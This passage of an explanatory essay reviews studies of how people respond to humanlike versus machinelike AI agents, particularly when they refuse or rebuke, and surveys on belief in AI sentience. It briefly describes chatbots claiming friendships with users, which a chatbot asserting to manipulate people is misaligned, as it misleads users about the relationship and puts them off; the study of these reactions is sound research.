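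The third experiment found behaviour closer to resentment. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Unlike people playing the robotic agent, those playing the humanlike one cooperated less as the game went on and retaliated against it even when this lowered their own score. Frustration alone doesn't easily explain punishing an opponent at one's own expense. Scott-Sharoni's explanation is that people subconsciously hold a humanlike AI to higher standards of social behaviour than a robotic one, or even another human.

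That theory also attributes resentment to disappointed expectations, but about how the agent treats people rather than how competent it is. It fits the mental-health users who felt betrayed by a chatbot they had considered a friend. It fits moral rebels less well, because people resent a rebel for behaving better than they did, while these players were reacting to an agent that wouldn't cooperate. The café owner might retaliate against a humanlike assistant if she saw its refusal as disloyalty, even if she didn't feel that it had shown her up.

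In a fourth experiment, set in a simulated self-driving car, no agent consistently got more compliance. Whether people complied depended on the agent, its driving style and the situation, though they still preferred the humanlike agent.

Acting more human doesn't guarantee that people will like a machine more. In *CompanionSim* (2026), 628 Americans found chatbots that behaved like companions slightly less likeable than other chatbots, and trusted their competence less. Participants were most consistently put off when a chatbot made claims about its relationship with the user, which also made it seem less humanlike. A participant in *Polite But Boring?* was annoyed that a chatbot was "trying so hard to convey a human emotion" when it could have been giving useful information. An assistant that refuses the review "as your friend" could therefore put the owner off both by withholding help and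 by claiming a friendship the owner doesn't recognise.

### Sympathy for a machine that seems to suffer

Attributing feelings to a machine might also reduce hostility by making people reluctant to hurt it. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of someone mistreating a robot. Those who saw a person kick and push a two-legged or humanoid robot were about 1.1 points angrier than those who saw a person pull the legs off a spider-like one. The level of violence probably doesn't explain the gap, since dismemberment seems at least as violent as kicking. But the people doing the kicking were also laughing, which may have made viewers angrier.

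Some viewers of the humanlike robots called the treatment bullying, while several viewers of the spider robot were just curious about how many legs it could lose. Viewers of the humanlike robots often said the treatment felt wrong even though they knew a robot has no feelings. So sympathy doesn't seem to require a firm belief that the machine suffers.

Chatbots without a body can evoke sympathy too. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), people felt more empathy for a chatbot that expressed emotions and were more willing to give it practical help. The increase in empathy statistically accounted for the increase in willingness to help.

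All these machines needed something from people or were their victims. A refusing assistant is in a stronger position, because it is withholding something the user wants. Sympathy may help if the assistant sounds distressed, as the robot with the soda-can tower did, but the owner has little reason to feel sorry for a machine that calmly tells her that her request is dishonest. People also sympathize less with a colleague who explains why the accounts are fraudulent than with one who is in tears over them.

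### Warm and competent chatbots

A friendly style might also make a machine seem more moral. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* that Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao tested this with 447 people in China. Participants first talked about stress for about six minutes with a chatbot that was either warm, using expressions of care and emojis, or formal and efficient. They then read a moral dilemma and the chatbot's answer, which either accepted harm to one person to save more people or refused to cause harm.

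Whether the chatbot's style was warm or formal made little difference by itself to how much moral agency or moral emotion (the ability to feel or express concern for others) people attributed to it. The effect of style depended on the stakes. When nobody's life was at risk, people tended to see more moral emotion in the warm chatbot and to trust it more. In life-and-death dilemmas, they saw more moral agency and moral emotion in the formal one, particularly when it recommended sacrificing one person to save several.

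If these results extend to refusals, a warm tone might help the café owner believe that the assistant objects out of concern for her customers, because the stakes are low. Someone who asks for help with something dangerous might take a sober refusal more seriously. But Zhang and Zhao measured trust and impressions of the chatbot's mind rather than resentment, and a user who sees more moral concern in a chatbot could feel either cared for or judged.

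Participants also attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot when it accepted the harm than when it refused to cause any. Zhang guesses that they took accepting the harm as a wish to save as many lives as possible. Refusing on principle evidently doesn't always make a machine seem more caring. However, the chatbot was answering a hypothetical question and wasn't refusing anything the participants wanted.

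The results also show how an experiment on resentment could mislead. A researcher could give one assistant emojis and another a formal tone, have both refuse the same request, and find that people resented them equally. That wouldn't show that perceived moral agency is irrelevant to resentment, because the difference in tone might not have changed how much moral agency people perceived.

### Which human the machine resembles

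A humanlike voice usually sounds like a man's or a woman's, and people apply their ideas about men and women to it. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, adapted the Battleship experiment for a small Nao robot. They presented it as either Bob or Alice by changing only its name, voice and subtitle colour. The 118 participants watched it answer a man or a woman with a pointed question or a rebuke.

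Men seemed to like the male robot, Bob, more after it rebuked someone, and the female robot, Alice, less after it gave the same rebuke. Women preferred refusals in which the robot and the person it refused were the same gender. Both men and women tended to find a robot of their own gender less harsh. Participants also thought the robot was too polite when it refused a man. The researchers suggest that people expect women to be nicer than men, so a rebuke from a female robot disappoints them more.

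These findings are tentative. Five factors (the participant's gender, the player's gender, the robot's gender, the request and the reply) give 31 possible effects on every measure, and one or two would look significant by chance. Many of the follow-up comparisons weren't significant, including the one between Bob's and Alice's rebukes.

If these results hold up, they complicate the prediction that similarity breeds resentment. A robot of your own gender should be a closer comparison, yet people found it less harsh. But these people were onlookers with no conduct of their own to defend, and similarity may make a critic more welcome only when the criticism is about someone else. The results also suggest that equally humanlike machines may annoy different people, so it isn't enough to ask how human a machine seems.

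### No general rule about robots and obedience

Earlier research on whether people do what robots tell them doesn't support a general rule that robotic machines always have more influence, though Scott-Sharoni's results might suggest one. McClurg (2025) summarises this research in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, as background to an unrelated experiment. In one study, people complied more with a robot security guard when they saw it as more humanlike. Four others varied how humanlike a robot was and found no significant effect. In a comparison between a robot and a human, people protested more when the robot told them to keep doing a tedious computer task.

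The robot's job may explain some of the disagreement. A guard gives orders, and looking human may make it seem to have more authority. A quiz partner offers information, which may seem more accurate if the robot sounds like a machine. McClurg also cites a study in which people complied more when the robot's tone suited the seriousness of the task, and Zhang and Zhao found something similar for chatbots.

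Compliance is an unreliable guide to resentment. A driver may obey a traffic warden and still resent him, and Scott-Sharoni's participants liked the agent they ignored. When a machine refuses, the user often has nothing to comply with, because the decision is already made.

### Are people seeing more of a mind in chatbots?

If resentment depends on the mind people see in a machine, it could grow as more people come to believe that chatbots have minds. The longest-running evidence comes from a survey of American adults that the Sentience Institute, a research group, ran in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and again in 2023. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, describe its results as the first nationally representative data on the subject. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report the results from late 2024 in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some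 AI Attitudes*.

More recent polls give much higher figures, but they asked different questions. The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, published a 2025 figure in *How the World Lives with AI*. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) reports a poll of 1,000 Americans.

| When and where | What people said | Share |
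|---|---|---|
| 2021, United States | Sentient AI already exists | 18% |
| 2023, United States | Sentient AI already exists | 19% |
| Late 2024, United States | Sentient AI already exists | 17% |
| 2025, many countries | They had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious | 36% |
| May 2026, United States | Non-human entities, such as animals, nature or robots, have feelings | 68% |

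The only question that researchers repeated got nearly the same answer all three times, so the table doesn't establish a rise. The 2025 question and the 2026 statement are hard to compare, since someone could say yes to the first because a chatbot had understood why they were upset, and agree with the second while thinking of a dog. Loose wording can also produce strange results. *AI and Consciousness*, for example, cites a study in which most users were willing to attribute at least some consciousness to a robot vacuum cleaner.

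Using AI doesn't necessarily make people believe in its sentience either. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey to a second group of Americans, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In this group, 64% had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample, but only 11% thought sentient AI existed. The two groups also differed in education, politics and religion, so experience with AI may not be why so few thought this.

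Those answers are two years old, and chatbots have changed a lot since. In August 2025 The Guardian quoted Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, as saying that more and more people were telling the company that talking to ChatGPT felt like talking to "someone". That may mean beliefs have changed, or just that more users were writing in.

People in the Collective Intelligence Project's research also described what had made an AI seem conscious. The answers listed by the project's research director, Zarinah Agnew, included that the AI gave the feedback the person expected and that it said it understood human feelings. An agreeable assistant does both. A refusal might make the AI seem less conscious, or it might be the first sign that the AI has a will of its own.

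The effect of a real rise on resentment would depend on what people came to believe. If more users thought chatbots had feelings, more of them should feel sorry for a distressed assistant, and more should feel betrayed by one they had confided in. Neither reaction requires them to feel morally inferior to it. If more users thought chatbots could judge right and wrong, a moral refusal should sting more, especially for people who had already done what the machine refused to do. The surveys in the table covered sentience, consciousness and feelings, so even a sharp rise in their figures wouldn't show that more people expect a chatbot to disapprove of them.
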